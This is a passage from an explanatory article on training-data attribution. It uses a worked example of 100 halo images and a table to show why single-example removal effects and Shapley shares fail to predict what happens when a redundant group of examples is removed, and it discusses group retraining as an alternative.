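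Attribution decay means that removing a single training example has less effect as the dataset grows, but an accurate method may still be able to estimate that effect. MAGIC accurately predicted the effects of removing 1 percent of an image classifier's training data when every random choice stayed fixed.

### Why single effects don't add up to a group's effect

Dai and Gifford suspect the cause is that many training images teach the model the same features, so the others can make up for the loss of any one. Text is also redundant. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) has a separate category for facts specific to one Wikipedia article that a model still gets right when retrained without it.

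In *When AI art has no author*, a WebWire press release about the image study, Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to a piece of data if removing that piece doesn't change the output. That is reasonable if attribution means the effect of a single removal. But the data as a whole could still have affected the output, and an artist's work could still have contributed to a result that many artists' work made possible.

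Suppose 100 training images show a halo, and a generator learns to draw halos if it is trained on at least five of these images. The output is 1 if the generator draws a halo and 0 if it doesn't. Removing any one image doesn't change the output, so each image has a removal effect of 0. The Shapley value divides the output equally, so each image gets 0.01. Neither set of scores predicts the output for every group of images.

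| Halo images removed | Actual change in output | Predicted from single removal effects | Predicted from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

No other way of scoring the images one by one would fix this, because the scores would have to add up to 0 for any 95 of the images but to 1 for all 100, which is impossible. Adding a correction for pairs wouldn't help much, since removing any two images also changes nothing. Redundancy therefore makes the sum of single effects smaller than the effect of removing the whole group. The sum can also be too large, as it was with the vanishing feature.

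A random half of the training data would almost always contain far more than five of the 100 halo images, so the generator would draw halos every time. An LDS based on such halves therefore couldn't distinguish a method that recognised the group's importance from one that scored all its images zero. To detect the effect, one has to remove most of the related images together.

Dai and Gifford say their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups. They also suggest that removing duplicates from the training data might make outputs easier to attribute by reducing redundancy. But deduplication wouldn't help when a model can learn the same thing from different images, as it can from the 100 images of halos.

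For groups that someone might remove, such as everything from one publisher or all images of one kind, measuring the effect of the whole group is safer than adding up the scores of individual examples. This takes one retrained model per group instead of one per example. *GUDA* (2026) does this for a generator trained on CIFAR-10, where leaving out each of the ten classes in turn takes only ten additional models. Even ten full training runs would be too many for a large language model, and unlearning a group is only a substitute for training without it.
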